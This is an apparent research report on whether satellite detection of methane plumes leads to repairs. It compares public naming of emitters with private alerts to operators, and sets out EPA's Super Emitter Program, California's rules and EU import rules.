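Kazakhstan joined the Global Methane Pledge at the end of 2023, while the dispute over Karaturun continued. Eurasianet's *Kazakhstan Struggles To Balance Oil Production With Environmental Goals* (2024) reports a planned methane cut of 4.9% from 2020 levels, at a cost of at least $1.4 billion. The pledge's target of a 30% cut applies to the world rather than to each member, but Kazakhstan's planned cut would contribute little towards it.

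Between October 2024 and March 2026, emissions stopped at eight Kazakh sites that UNEP had been monitoring. In September 2025 Kazakhstan signed an agreement with the Global Methane Hub, which funds work on methane, to write the country's first national methane plan. Carbon Mapper says the plan will use satellites, including Tanager-1, to find large releases from oil, gas and waste.

At the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, the Kazakh environment minister and the head of the Hub were still discussing how to carry out the agreement. Lifenews.kz's *Встреча с главой Global Methane Hub* reports that they also discussed creating a national methane office and extending the work to coal and farming. The plan therefore can't explain most of the repairs, which came before Kazakhstan had any staff or rules the plan might provide.

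UNEP's 12 November statement, reproduced by Business News This Week, also lists Kazakhstan among the four countries with newly confirmed cases. The five cases together had emitted 125,000 tonnes of methane, but UNEP didn't give Kazakhstan's share or identify the site. Kazakhstan's total number of cases could be nine or ten, or still eight if UNEP had already counted the case in August.

### What could explain the differences?

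| | Turkmenistan | Algeria | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| National or state companies | Türkmengaz and Türkmennebit | Sonatrach | KazMunayGas, which did not run Karaturun |
| MARS alerts in the year to August 2026 | 192 | Not stated | 38 |
| Confirmed repairs | 8 | At least 1 | At least 8 |
| Joined the Global Methane Pledge | December 2023 | Not a member as of November 2025 | End of 2023 |

Turkmenistan received five times as many alerts as Kazakhstan but made the same number of repairs over nearly the same period. Limited capacity is one possible reason. UNEP has pointed to Turkmenistan's shortage of detection equipment and outdated infrastructure, according to Progres.Online's *UNEP highlights reaction to methane emissions in Turkmenistan*. If each country has only enough staff and equipment to handle a few large leaks a year, the one with more leaks will fix a smaller share of them.

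A lack of interest could produce the same result. Aris argues that Turkmenistan ignored leaks because it had so much gas. The low response rate fits this explanation slightly better, because answering an alert takes much less equipment than repairing a pipeline. But someone still has to visit the site to find the cause, so a shortage of trained staff could reduce both responses and repairs.

Access to export markets is another possible motive. Most of Turkmenistan's gas exports go to China, but its foreign minister said in April 2026 that supplying Europe was a priority. The EU is phasing in methane requirements for imported fuel from January 2027. On 1 October 2026, officials from the Turkmen parliament, ministries and both state companies met to review the country's methane rules against international standards, including the EU's, according to Trend's *Turkmenistan reviews methane rules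 amid EU requirements for gas imports*.

Such meetings show the government's interest in the European market, but not that this interest led to the repairs. The pipeline that could carry large volumes of Turkmen gas across the Caspian doesn't exist yet. Algeria already sold gas to Europe when the reports about Hassi R'Mel appeared, so access to that market had not prevented decades of leaks there. But Europe had no comparable import rules at the time, so Algeria's earlier record can't show what effect the rules will have.

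In Turkmenistan, diplomatic attention followed press exposure. Aris cites unnamed sources in Ashgabat, the capital, who said press scrutiny was the critical step that led the government to work with the UN and the EU. But the press reports, the talks with Kerry and the prospect of gas sales all came in the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. Joining the pledge was evidently not necessary for a repair, since Algeria fixed the Hassi Messaoud leak without joining. Turkmenistan did join, but its emissions have not obviously fallen. Both countries' repairs involved direct contact with IMEO, but IMEO also contacts many governments that do nothing.

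The cost of repairs could also explain which leaks remain. Repairing a corroded gas line saves gas that the operator can sell. Relighting a flare in an oil field earns nothing, and selling the gas instead of burning it may require new pipes and compressors. At least three of the eight Turkmen repairs were in gas-producing areas far from the Caspian oil fields where UCLA found its 15 sites. This fits the cost explanation, but UNEP hasn't published what each repair cost.

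Baker reports in *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions from oil and gas field* that operators often take one to eight months to make repairs after a MARS alert, and sometimes over a year. Some of the Turkmen and Algerian sources that still emit may therefore be awaiting repair, though others may have no repair planned.

The effect of state ownership is the hardest to isolate. The foreign-run fields on Turkmenistan's coast had no detected super-emitters, but a private company in Kazakhstan, Buzachi Neft, had the largest blowout and denied the size of the leak. Kazakhstan could fine Buzachi Neft, whereas a fine on a state company mostly moves money between public accounts. To compare state and private companies properly, researchers would need to know who ran each repaired and unrepaired site, but UNEP does not name the operators.

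## Does public naming work better than private notice?

Nobody seems to have compared public naming with private notice on similar methane sources. The closest experiment, on other pollutants in China, found that public complaints reduced pollution more than private ones did. For methane there are only individual cases, in which the named operators usually gave an explanation, made a promise or did not respond. Outside Turkmenistan, none of the main cases ended in a confirmed repair that clearly resulted from the publicity.

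### From private emails to named rankings

A monitor gives private notice when it tells only the operator, the regulator or the government about a leak. In public naming, a monitor or journalist publishes the location of the site and the name of the company that runs it. Many monitors do something in between.

| Form | Who learns about the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential commercial data | The paying customer | GHGSat's monitoring for oil companies |
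| Private alert | The operator, regulator or government | OGCI's campaigns |
| Private alert, published later | The same people first, then anyone who visits the website | MARS, after 30 days |
| Public map without operators' names | Anyone who looks | Carbon Mapper's data portal |
| Named ranking or news article | The wider public | UCLA's landfill list of April 2026 |

A private alert works mainly by telling the operator something it didn't know. *Access to Monitoring Data Reduces Methane Intensity at Operational Oil and Gas* describes a test of this at 46 well sites and production facilities in two US basins. In one basin, operators could see live data and receive alerts for 7.5 months, then lost access for about six weeks. Emissions had been falling, but methane intensity rose by an implied 60% or more after the cut-off. In the other basin, operators kept their access for all ten months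 and emissions fell. This supports the idea that information alone leads to repairs, although access was cut only once, in one basin, and something else could have changed at the same time. A satellite alert also contains far less information than a live feed.

Publicity adds little if the operator would have fixed the leak anyway. It is supposed to help when the operator already knows about the methane or doesn't want to act, because it alerts investors, customers, voters and regulators. After a large Russian leak in 2021, for example, analysts at VTB Capital in Moscow warned that the news could hurt sentiment on Gazprom's shares, even though the plume equalled only 0.1% of the company's 2019 emissions.

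However, investors have little influence over the largest emitters. According to Greenpeace USA's *Energy Transfer Flare*, 23 of the 25 largest oil and gas plumes on UCLA's global list for 2025 came from state-owned companies in Turkmenistan, Iran and Venezuela. Gizmodo's *Satellite images reveal mega leaks of potent greenhouse gas* reports that only one site on the list was in the United States.

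### How Kayrros ties a plume to a company

Much of the early journalism relied on Kayrros, whose analysts look for methane plumes in free images from TROPOMI. They then estimate a plume's emission rate and point of origin with a dispersion model, which simulates how wind spreads the gas. *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (Lauvaux, Giron and colleagues, 2021) analysed hundreds of very large releases in TROPOMI images from 2019 and 2020. It estimated that such releases equal 8–12% of the methane from global oil and gas production.

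The next step is to compare the estimated origin with a map of pipelines and other equipment. Bloomberg's *Gazprom says routine work triggered methane spotted from space* describes two plumes that began within about 2 km of a Russian pipeline corridor. That is much less than the width of a TROPOMI pixel, so the match was only suggestive, and reporters asked nearby companies whether they had released gas and looked for official filings that matched the time and place.

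### What companies told reporters

In June 2020 the Reuters journalist Shadia Nasralla reported two leaks on the Yamal pipeline, which carries Siberian gas to Europe. Kayrros put one at 93 tonnes of methane an hour and the other at 17. Satellites had recorded the leaks the previous autumn, but Kayrros did not tell Gazprom, the operator, until June. Both the private notice and the publicity came too late to stop a short release. Gazprom did not immediately reply to Reuters. Earlier that month it had said 0.29% of the gas in its pipelines escaped, which it considered in line with the best global practice.

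A year later Gazprom did reply, about a plume that Kayrros had detected over Tatarstan on 4 June 2021 and estimated at 395 tonnes an hour. Bloomberg's *Huge Methane Leak Spotted by Satellite Came From Gazprom Pipeline* reports that Gazprom took responsibility and said an emergency repair had released 1,830 tonnes. The two figures are consistent if gas escaped at Kayrros's rate for a little over four and a half hours.

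Gazprom also accepted responsibility for a plume on 24 May, which Kayrros had estimated at 214 tonnes an hour. The company attributed it to two days of planned maintenance that released 900,000 cubic metres of gas, or about 610 tonnes. That averages 13 tonnes an hour over 48 hours, so the two figures are consistent only if most of the gas escaped within about three hours. Press attention had at least led Gazprom to give figures that outsiders could compare with the satellite estimate. But Gazprom said its releases were within Russian standards, and it promised no repair because the work that caused them was already over.

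The plumes continued. When Bloomberg asked about four more, Gazprom acknowledged two without saying which. Bloomberg's *Russia’s Gazprom Released Five Methane Plumes During Pipe Repairs* reports that, after another set of repairs, the company said it had avoided as much as 80% of the possible emissions, compared with the 22% it had claimed for the emergency in Tatarstan. Companies can capture more gas when they plan the work in advance, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gazprom's practices had improved, and both figures come from Gazprom itself.

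Two cases in Texas show how much identifying an emitter depends on official records. Bloomberg's *Mysterious Methane Plumes Spotted Above Texas Oil and Gas Fields* (2021) reports that one pipeline company denied any release that could explain the plumes, another said it knew of none and a third didn't answer. State regulators couldn't identify the source either. In March 2022, Kayrros detected what it called the most severe US plume in a year. World Oil's *Unregulated Texas gathering line leaks methane* reports that an operator's filing with the state matched the time and place of that plume. The Big Cowboy pipeline, run by a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, had broken at 8:08 a.m. and leaked until 9:17.

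EDF estimated that the pipeline break released about 900 tonnes of methane. Energy Transfer said it had notified the authorities immediately and was investigating, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas pipeline leaks 16,000 cars’ worth of methane in ‘ultra-emitter’ event*. The state's pipeline regulator opened its own investigation. The leak had ended after 69 minutes, so the coverage could at most help prevent future leaks.

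In Bangladesh, publicity led to an inquiry but no known repair. Bloomberg's *Mysterious plumes of methane gas appear over Bangladesh* (2021) reported that the 12 highest emission rates Kayrros had detected so far that year were all in the country, with no clear source. GHGSat then traced about 4 tonnes an hour to the Matuail landfill in Dhaka. Local experts and the city authority that runs the landfill called that figure "unbelievable", according to The Business Standard's *Matuail landfill emits 4 tonnes of methane every hour*. The environment ministry formed a committee to investigate. GHGSat's president said the landfill was too small a source to explain the methane over the city, as *Landfill in Bangladesh is leaking huge quantities of methane* reports.

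Coarse satellite images make it hard to identify methane sources in cities. Bloomberg's *Methane plumes in Pakistan put landfills in the spotlight* describes a plume over Lahore that Kayrros estimated at 126 tonnes an hour. That is nearly 17 times the rate of the top landfill on UCLA's 2025 list, so a single landfill is unlikely to explain it. Other coverage didn't focus on individual operators. Sky News (2023), for example, used Kayrros's analysis to report about 1,300 super-emitters worldwide so far that year. Such a total can raise concern about methane without putting pressure on any particular company.

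### UCLA's rankings

UCLA's STOP Methane Project began publishing rankings in November 2025, using Carbon Mapper's public data. Cara Horowitz, who helps lead the project, writes in Legal Planet's *Methane, Exposed* (2026) that she hopes the lists will increase public pressure. The first oil and gas list was global. A separate US top ten, in the version with data to March 2026, includes only sites with at least three plumes in 2025 and a persistence of 50% or more. Seven of the ten are in Texas, according to UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025* (2026).

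The landfill ranking of 20 April 2026 went further and named a "potentially responsible operator" for each site. UCLA's STOP Methane Project's *Spotlight on the Top 25 Methane Plumes in 2025* (2026) explains that researchers identified operators from maps, government records, company websites and press reports. They included only landfills with at least two quantified plumes and observations on at least two days, so a single pass can't put a landfill on the list. Each site's rate is an average over all passes, including any without a plume, but one extreme reading can still raise it considerably.

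The main dispute at the Seymen landfill near Istanbul was whether satellite readings represented its usual emissions. UCLA's average was 7.4 tonnes of methane an hour from January 2025 to May 2026. The Korea Times' *As COP31 comes to Turkey, satellites reveal landfill methane problem* (2026) reports that Turkey's environment ministry said such data could not be used to measure annual emissions, which UCLA had already acknowledged. ISTAC, the city company that runs the landfill, said emissions were usually 4 to 6 tonnes an hour and that one reading of 12 tonnes had raised the average. About 30 hectares had been uncovered for work on the gas pipes on the day of that reading.

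ISTAC's objection is reasonable, but the source is still huge by its own figures. Even 4 tonnes an hour is 40 times the super-emitter threshold and more than the lowest rate in UCLA's top 25, which is 3.6 tonnes. In Chile, the landfill company KDM similarly complained that UNEP's list of the largest sources relied on a single measurement in early 2026 (The Star's *This landfill in Chile is one of the world's largest methane gas* (2026)). UCLA's average of 5.5 tonnes an hour for KDM's landfill at Tiltil used 2025 data, so that objection doesn't explain the high rate.

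*Action on Methane from Landfills*, by UCLA's STOP Methane Project, reports more encouraging results elsewhere and concludes that once emissions became visible, "action followed". In Indonesia, a social media post about the Bantar Gebang landfill spread to the national press. The environment minister then promised to work on the problem with Jakarta's governor, and South Jakarta promised to stop sending waste there from 2027. In India, the Bombay High Court cited the ranking, sent two judges on a surprise inspection of the Kanjur Marg landfill and warned the city that it might have to close the site.

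That conclusion is too strong. Local people had already petitioned the Indian court about the smell, and UNEP published a list that apparently included the same landfill three days after UCLA's. In Chile, the action cited was a prime-time television interview. The Indonesian promises are more concrete, but waste already in the ground will keep producing methane after deliveries stop, and sending new waste to another landfill could move the emissions there. None of the three examples includes a measured fall in emissions.

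Some Chilean operators do plan improvements. Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Tres rellenos sanitarios chilenos entran el top 10 de mayores emisiones* (2026) reports a gas-capture project at Tiltil, helped by carbon-market finance, and a battery project at Talagante that should increase the landfill's methane reductions by 30%. The operators have commercial reasons to go ahead with both projects. The two landfill rankings both used data from 2025, so they can't show whether publicity helped.

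American oil and gas companies have mostly stayed silent. A later UCLA ranking of three US basins linked Energy Transfer to 75 plumes, three times as many as the next company. National Herald's *Satellite analysis identifies US as ‘super-emitters’ of planet-heating methane* reports that Energy Transfer didn't answer questions about its top-ranked site, near Shreveport in Louisiana. Three of the ten largest sources, including the top two, showed no plume on the latest satellite passes. But those passes came before UCLA published the ranking, so the ranking can't have caused the plumes to stop.

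Energy Transfer and Targa Resources also did not answer questions about a report on New Mexico by the campaign groups Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks, and EOG Resources declined to comment. Redfern (2026), in *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas*, found state officials more responsive. The environment secretary said the leaks showed a need for enforceable rules on super-emitters. His department hadn't seen the report, but it was already using Carbon Mapper's data to choose which companies to investigate.

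### The closest experiment

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, compared public and private complaints about polluting firms across China. Continuous monitors recorded when a firm broke its emission limits, and the researchers randomly assigned firms to a control group or to one of the complaint groups. According to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, volunteers either complained privately to the regulator or the firm, or posted publicly on the social network Weibo. For half of the public complaints, the researchers paid a company to add likes and shares. The experiment covered nearly 3,000 violations over eight months.

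Public complaints to the regulator substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had a smaller effect. The published version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests that public complaints made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about public anger over pollution. Because of random assignment, differences between the firms are unlikely to explain the effects on violations and emissions, so this is much stronger evidence than any of the methane cases.

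But every firm that drew a complaint in the experiment had broken a legal limit, according to its own official monitor, and the regulator had the power to act. Many methane plumes come from venting that the law allows. In Turkmenistan the state owns the polluter, and a regulator may have little freedom to confront it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about places like New Mexico than about the fields with the largest plumes.

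Researchers could study the effect of public naming without an experiment by comparing methane near named and unnamed sites, before and after the naming. *Rapid Increases in Methane Concentrations following August 2020 Suspension* uses this kind of comparison to study the removal of a rule rather than publicity. It compares methane near US oil and gas sites with methane elsewhere, before and after the federal government dropped its leak-repair requirements. Average concentrations near the sites rose by 5 parts per billion relative to other areas.

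Studies of public naming would have to allow for how sites get onto a ranking. Suppose a landfill has four readings of 5 tonnes an hour and one of 12. Its average of 6.4 tonnes may put it on the list. If the next year's readings are all 5 tonnes, the average falls by 22% without any repair. Comparing the listed sites with those that narrowly missed the list would reduce this problem.

### The arguments for privacy and publicity

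Supporters of private notice argue that repairs depend on cooperation. Carbon Mapper (2026) made this point when it announced its partnership with IMEO, saying that data isn't enough without close work with governments and industry. Private alerts can also arrive while a leak is still going on. In Oman, operators fixed a faulty valve and a leaking flowline within 48 hours of an alert, according to *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025). UCLA's April ranking, by contrast, included observations that were over a year old. But the quick repairs are selected successes, and most MARS alerts get no reply.

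A monitor may also name the wrong company. Tom Pyle, president of the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group that supports fossil fuels, points out that UCLA could match fewer than a third of the plumes in its three-basin study to a likely operator. In *Advocacy Masked as Science Is Used by Greenpeace to Target Companies*, he also complains that Greenpeace used the results against Energy Transfer, which had won a lawsuit against the environmental group. UCLA describes the operators it names only as "potentially responsible" and invites corrections. But the unmatched plumes still weaken comparisons between companies, because an operator with clear public records is easier to name than one whose wells sit among several others. A large company will also have more plumes because it has more equipment.

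Monitors that name emitters publicly could also lose access to sites and information, especially in countries where they need the government's permission. The cases here offer little evidence of this. Gazprom kept answering reporters, and ISTAC explained its highest reading in detail. UCLA says the operator of the Mumbai landfill has been investigating its emissions. But answering questions is easier than letting foreign inspectors onto a site, and IMEO's work in Algeria and Yemen depended on direct contact with officials and company staff.

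The main argument for publicity is that an operator can ignore a private alert without consequence. UCLA's project started from the view that emissions data often need "significant amplification" before anyone acts (Legal Planet, *Pointing a Finger at Methane*, 2025). MARS's record partly supports this view. MARS publishes its detections, but few people outside the field are likely to see them, and most of its alerts still go unanswered. This suggests that publication puts little pressure on operators when few people notice it.

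Emitters can also ignore public naming with little consequence. Journalists linked Energy Transfer to a very large plume in 2022, and the company still did not answer questions about its methane in 2026. Publicity seems to have achieved most where someone other than the emitter had power over the site, such as the court in Mumbai or the government in Indonesia. Private notice makes more sense for a broken valve that the operator doesn't know about and would want to fix.

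A monitor can also use both, by alerting the operator privately first and naming it publicly only if it doesn't act. IMEO or Carbon Mapper could test whether naming helps by sending private alerts about a group of similar sources, publicising a random half of those still emitting after 30 days, and comparing the two halves on later satellite passes.

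## What must an operator do by law when an outsider detects a plume?

US federal law does not yet require an operator to do anything when an outsider detects a methane plume. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created such a duty in March 2024, postponed it until 22 January 2027 and has now proposed to abolish it. California law imposes a similar duty on operators. The European Union has no authority over operators abroad, so its methane law puts duties on the companies that import their fuel.

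### How the Super Emitter Program would work

The federal duty comes from the Super Emitter Program, part of the oil and gas rules that EPA published on 8 March 2024. EPA wanted the program to catch large, intermittent releases, which it estimated cause almost half of the sector's methane emissions (Harvard EELP, *EPA Final Methane Rule*, 2024). Texas asked a federal appeals court to review the rules the day they were published (State of Texas, 2024).

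The rule for newer sites, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Subpart OOOOb* (2025), defines a super-emitter event as a release at or near an oil and gas facility that someone detects remotely and measures at 100 kg of methane an hour or more. Because the test uses the measured rate, a leak of 150 kg an hour doesn't count if the measurement is 50% too low (75 kg), while a leak of 70 kg an hour counts if the measurement is 50% too high (105 kg).

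Only a notifier certified by EPA can start the process. Anyone except the site's operator and the regulators may apply, but applicants must show how they check their data and identify a site's operator. They must also use a satellite, aircraft or mobile method that EPA has approved separately. A plume on Carbon Mapper's public map therefore triggers no federal duty by itself. A leak that operators notice themselves doesn't trigger one either, according to EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* (2024), although other leak rules may still apply.

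EPA can remove a notifier that persistently makes serious errors, such as naming the wrong operator, or that breaks the law, for example by trespassing. An operator can also ask EPA to remove a notifier after receiving more than three faulty notices from it about the same site. An inspection that finds nothing does not prove the notifier wrong, which protects notifiers when a leak is intermittent. EPA expected to settle most disputes about errors within three months.

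| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Send the detection to EPA | Certified notifier | 15 days after detection |
| Check the notice and forward it | EPA | None stated |
| Start an investigation | Operator | 5 days after EPA's notice |
| Finish the investigation and report | Operator | 15 days after EPA's notice |
| Report the end of a continuing release | Operator | 5 business days after it ends |

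Even if EPA forwarded every notice on the day it arrived, an operator could legally report 30 days after the detection. EPA also planned to forward notices that passed the 15-day mark while it was checking them, if the notifier had submitted them on time. California's oil and gas operators typically inspected within about a day of receiving an email, even though they had no such deadline, so the federal deadlines would mainly put pressure on operators that would otherwise ignore an alert.

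### What the operator must find out and report

The notifier gives the plume's coordinates to four decimal places (a precision of about 11 m) and names the operators of any oil and gas facility within 50 m of that point. An operator with no facility within that distance can report this to EPA and need do nothing more.

Fifty metres is a tight limit for a satellite, since teams using the same EMIT data agreed on a plume's origin only to within 50 to 110 m. An ordinary error could therefore point to the wrong operator, or to nobody, especially when the source is a single wellhead rather than a large processing plant.

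An operator inside the limit must look for the source. It can check maintenance records, flare data, recent leak surveys and any continuous monitors, or scan the whole site with an infrared camera or a handheld detector. It doesn't have to take all of these steps if it finds the source, but if it finds nothing, it must certify that it took every step that applied.

In its report to EPA, the operator identifies the source and states whether federal rules cover the equipment. If the release is ongoing, the operator must also explain how and by what date it will end the release. An official signs the report and acknowledges that a knowingly false statement can lead to a fine or imprisonment. This signed acknowledgment is a stronger check than IMEO or CARB had when they relied on what operators chose to tell them.

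The duty to repair is much narrower than the duty to investigate. If the methane comes from a leaking component that the federal rules cover, the operator must repair it by the deadlines in those rules. If it comes from venting that the rules allow, the operator can report the cause and change nothing. *EPA's Super Emitter Program* (Marsh, 2024) also describes the duty to mitigate as limited to sources that already have federal requirements. Operators could often have no duty to repair, since a fifth of CARB's oil and gas alerts concerned normal operation.

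An operator's duties also depend on the age of the site. The version of the rule that J. J. Keller reprints covers facilities built or substantially altered after 6 December 2022. J. J. Keller's *§60.5371 What standards apply to super-emitter events?* (2024) sets out nearly identical duties for some older well sites and compressor stations. EPA has given states until 22 January 2027 to submit their required plans for existing facilities.

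EPA would publish each notice when it was sent, but would withhold the operator's name until the operator's report confirmed it. If the operator missed the deadline, EPA intended to publish the name anyway, provided it had good reason to think it had the right operator. An operator can keep its name out of the record by ignoring a private alert, but could not do so by ignoring an EPA notice.

### Did any alert go through the programme?

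As of January 2026, almost certainly no operator had received a valid third-party notice under EPA's rule. In October 2024, seven months after EPA published the rule, Marsh reported that no third party had applied to become a notifier. Carbon Mapper applied on 5 November. EPA's *Third-Party Certifications* lists it as the only certified notifier and its technology as still under review in January 2026. Carbon Mapper could not submit a valid notice without an approved technology.

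The technology on that list is an airborne system rather than the Tanager satellites. A notifier that changes its technology has to be recertified, so Carbon Mapper would probably have needed another approval before reporting satellite detections.

Under the 2024 rule, an applicant would receive conditional approval if EPA did not act on its technology application in time. In July 2025, EPA suspended this provision along with the programme itself, because it said it had no need to review technology for a programme that wasn't running. It confirmed the decision that December in its *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025).

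In July, EPA explained the delay by saying it had met "unanticipated difficulties and concerns" and needed more time to run the programme lawfully and effectively, according to Babst Calland, a US law firm. Some commenters objected that EPA was relying on speculation and isolated incidents and had no data showing that the programme was unworkable. EPA replied that its view had changed with experience. No operator had yet had to answer a notice, so that experience can only have come from setting up the programme and handling applications.

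Other objectors said that a delay would increase pollution and deprive Native American tribes of information about large leaks. EPA answered that it lacked the data to estimate the effect on emissions, and that anyone can still report a leak to the agency. But a report from an uncertified outsider does not start the 5-day and 15-day deadlines, so the operator does not have to investigate or reply.

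The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and a dozen other groups sued within hours of the July announcement. According to EDF, the case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington when EPA confirmed the delay later that year.

### EPA's case for abolishing it

EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, announced the plan on 7 October 2026 at a meeting of New Mexico's oil and gas association, according to Common Dreams' *Trump 'Environmental Destruction Agency Continues Its Rampage' With Methane Pollution Rollback*. EPA formally proposed it on 27 October. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the proposal would end both the federal programme and the requirement for states to adopt their own versions.

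EPA argues, among other practical points, that in 2024 it did not know enough about how common large releases were, how long they lasted or what caused them (quoted in a National Law Review summary of the proposal). Satellites have since supplied some of this information, but the cause and duration of a release can't be determined from a single plume. The programme EPA proposes to abolish would have required operators to report both, making it one of the best ways to get the missing information.

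EPA also argues that the programme would add little, because other rules already require operators to look for leaks and repair them. CARB's survey partly supports this, since operators thought routine inspections would have missed only four of 19 leaks. But repairing a leak sooner can still prevent a lot of methane emissions when the source emits hundreds of kilograms an hour.

The same proposal would weaken some of the inspections that EPA relies on for this argument. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear how many of those other requirements will survive. Under one option, operators of sites that produce the equivalent of no more than 15 barrels of oil a day would no longer have to inspect them with instruments, and would instead look, listen and smell for leaks four times a year. EPA classes about 783,000 of the country's 990,000 wells as marginal because they produce so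 little, though some share a site with other wells and might not qualify for this option.

Jon Goldstein of EDF says in KJZZ's *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026) that old, low-producing wells cause most of the methane from oil and gas production. If he is right, EPA would relax inspections at the source of much of the methane while also removing the outside check. But many of those wells may leak less than 100 kg an hour, which is too little for the Super Emitter Program to have ever covered them individually.

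According to the National Law Review (2026), EPA doubts that the Clean Air Act lets it certify outsiders whose reports then oblige a company to investigate. The doubt covers both section 111, which lets EPA set emission standards for industrial sources, and section 114, which lets it demand information from them. This legal objection concerns who may start an investigation, so evidence that alerts lead to repairs can't resolve it.

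A broader legal dispute could affect the rest of the methane rules. In September 2026, EPA proposed interpreting section 111 as not allowing it to regulate greenhouse gases from power plants to address climate change. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane Standards* discusses how EPA might reconcile that interpretation with continuing to regulate methane from oil and gas.

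The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil and gas trade group, welcomed the proposal as more workable. EPA estimates an economic benefit of $45 billion for the whole package, including the changes to flaring and well inspections, so that figure can't be used as the cost of the Super Emitter Program. Goldstein argues that companies recover much of the cost of stopping leaks by selling the gas. KJZZ also quotes Paasha Mahdavi, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who says the government needs outsiders' help to find leaks that are hard to see.

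EPA published the proposal in the Federal Register on 29 October, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions To Oil And Natural Gas Methane Standards* (2026). The National Law Review lists a virtual hearing on 16 November and a comment deadline of 16 December. The programme is due to start 37 days later. If EPA hasn't finished by then and doesn't postpone the programme again, it will start while EPA is still trying to abolish it. Even then, operators would receive no notices until EPA approved a notifier's technology.

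### State duties that don't depend on EPA

The National Law Review notes that some states run or are developing similar programmes. In California, the clearest case, CARB buys its own satellite data, alerts operators directly and requires oil and gas companies to investigate. CARB doesn't need EPA certification or technology approval to do this, so the state can continue if the federal programme ends.

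Colorado has regulated methane from oil and gas sites under its own rules since 2014, and operators there must still look for leaks and repair them whatever EPA decides. But a duty to inspect on a schedule doesn't require an operator to respond to an outsider's report. A large leak that begins the day after an inspection could continue until the next one unless somebody reports it and the operator chooses to act.

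Repeal would have more effect in states without strong rules of their own. EPA originally intended to require every state with existing oil and gas sites to include third-party alerts in its plan for those sites. If the repeal goes through, states could still include the alerts but wouldn't have to.

### The European Union's indirect approach

The EU's methane law, Regulation 2024/1787, came into force in August 2024. It requires operators inside the EU to measure their emissions and repair leaks. But the EU imports most of its oil and gas, so most of the methane associated with the fuel it burns escapes in countries where the law does not apply.

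Articles 27 to 29 place obligations on importers. Under Article 27, they must report each year what they know about how their suppliers measure and limit methane, or explain why they couldn't get the information. Under Article 28, from 1 January 2027, an importer with a contract signed or renewed since August 2024 must show that the producer's measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) is equivalent to the EU's. For older contracts, importers only have to make reasonable efforts to do so. A producer can qualify by reporting to a high standard under OGMP 2.0, among other ways.

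Article 29 covers methane intensity, the amount of methane emitted for each unit of fuel produced. Importers were due to start reporting it in 2028, with a maximum to follow in 2030. These articles give a foreign operator's customers a reason to ask it for measurements, and eventually for lower emissions, but none of them requires the operator to repair a particular leak.

Article 31, the part that deals directly with plumes, provides for a global monitoring tool and a rapid reaction mechanism, both of which were due in 2026. The tool would use satellite data to publish the location and size of large sources. The mechanism covers very large releases inside or outside the EU. When a release occurs outside the EU, the Commission can contact the country's government, ask what is happening and press for a repair. The government can refuse, and refusing does not by itself bar the country's fuel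 from the EU.

The mechanism therefore has much the same weakness as MARS, which also depends on a government's willingness to reply. The Commission may get more answers because it represents a large customer, but only if exporters believe they could eventually lose sales by ignoring it.

That threat has become less immediate. After pressure from the United States and some member states, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2026 to move the MRV requirement for imports from 2027 to 2029 and the reporting of methane intensity from 2028 to 2030. The deal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so importers still have to prepare for the original MRV deadline of 1 January 2027, even though it may soon be postponed.

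### One plume under three sets of rules

Suppose a satellite detects a plume of 400 kg of methane an hour at a well on 1 March 2027. The operator's legal duties then depend on where the well is.

| | Texas, if EPA ends the programme | Texas, if the programme runs | California | Foreign field selling to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely sender of an alert | The monitor, if it chooses | EPA | CARB | IMEO, usually through the government |
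| Duty to investigate because of the alert | None under federal law | Yes, within 5 days | Yes | None under EU law |
| Duty to repair | If existing leak rules apply | If existing leak rules apply | If state leak rules apply | Depends on the country's own law |

In Texas, with the programme running, a certified notifier would have until 16 March to tell EPA. If EPA took three days to check the notice, the operator would have to start investigating by 24 March and report by 3 April. If the leak continued at a steady rate until the report, it would release about 317 tonnes of methane in those 33 days. Without the programme, the monitor could still write to the operator, and many operators would probably want to stop losing gas. But an operator that ignored the message would break no federal rule unless its own inspections found the leak and it then failed to make a required repair.

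In California, CARB's system would normally send an email within days. In the state's aircraft campaigns, the median time from detection to repair was 8 days for oil and gas. This leak would release about 77 tonnes in that time. The difference between the two totals shows that a legal deadline achieves little if it is much longer than a willing operator needs. It isn't a fair comparison of the two laws, because the Texan total assumes that the operator uses all the time it is allowed, while the Californian total reflects what operators typically did.

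At the foreign field, IMEO would aim to send an alert by 16 March and would publish the detection 30 days later. The operator would not have to reply to the EU. Its European customer might have to show that the field's emissions are properly measured, starting in 2027 under current law or in 2029 under the provisional deal. One plume would not make that customer's contract unlawful, but repeated plumes at a field where the operator reports almost no methane could lead an auditor to question the operator's figures.

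## Did satellites push companies to measure methane instead of estimating it?

Members of OGMP 2.0, UNEP's voluntary reporting programme, have moved quickly from estimating their methane emissions to measuring them, but satellites were probably not the main reason. Nearly all the earliest members were European companies that joined before UNEP sent any satellite alerts, and several companies with well-publicised leaks had still not joined by October 2025.

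### How an estimate can miss a large leak

A company can estimate a site's methane without visiting it. An engineer counts the equipment and multiplies the number of items of each type by an emission factor, a standard rate for that type:

estimated emissions = sum of (number of items × emission factor)

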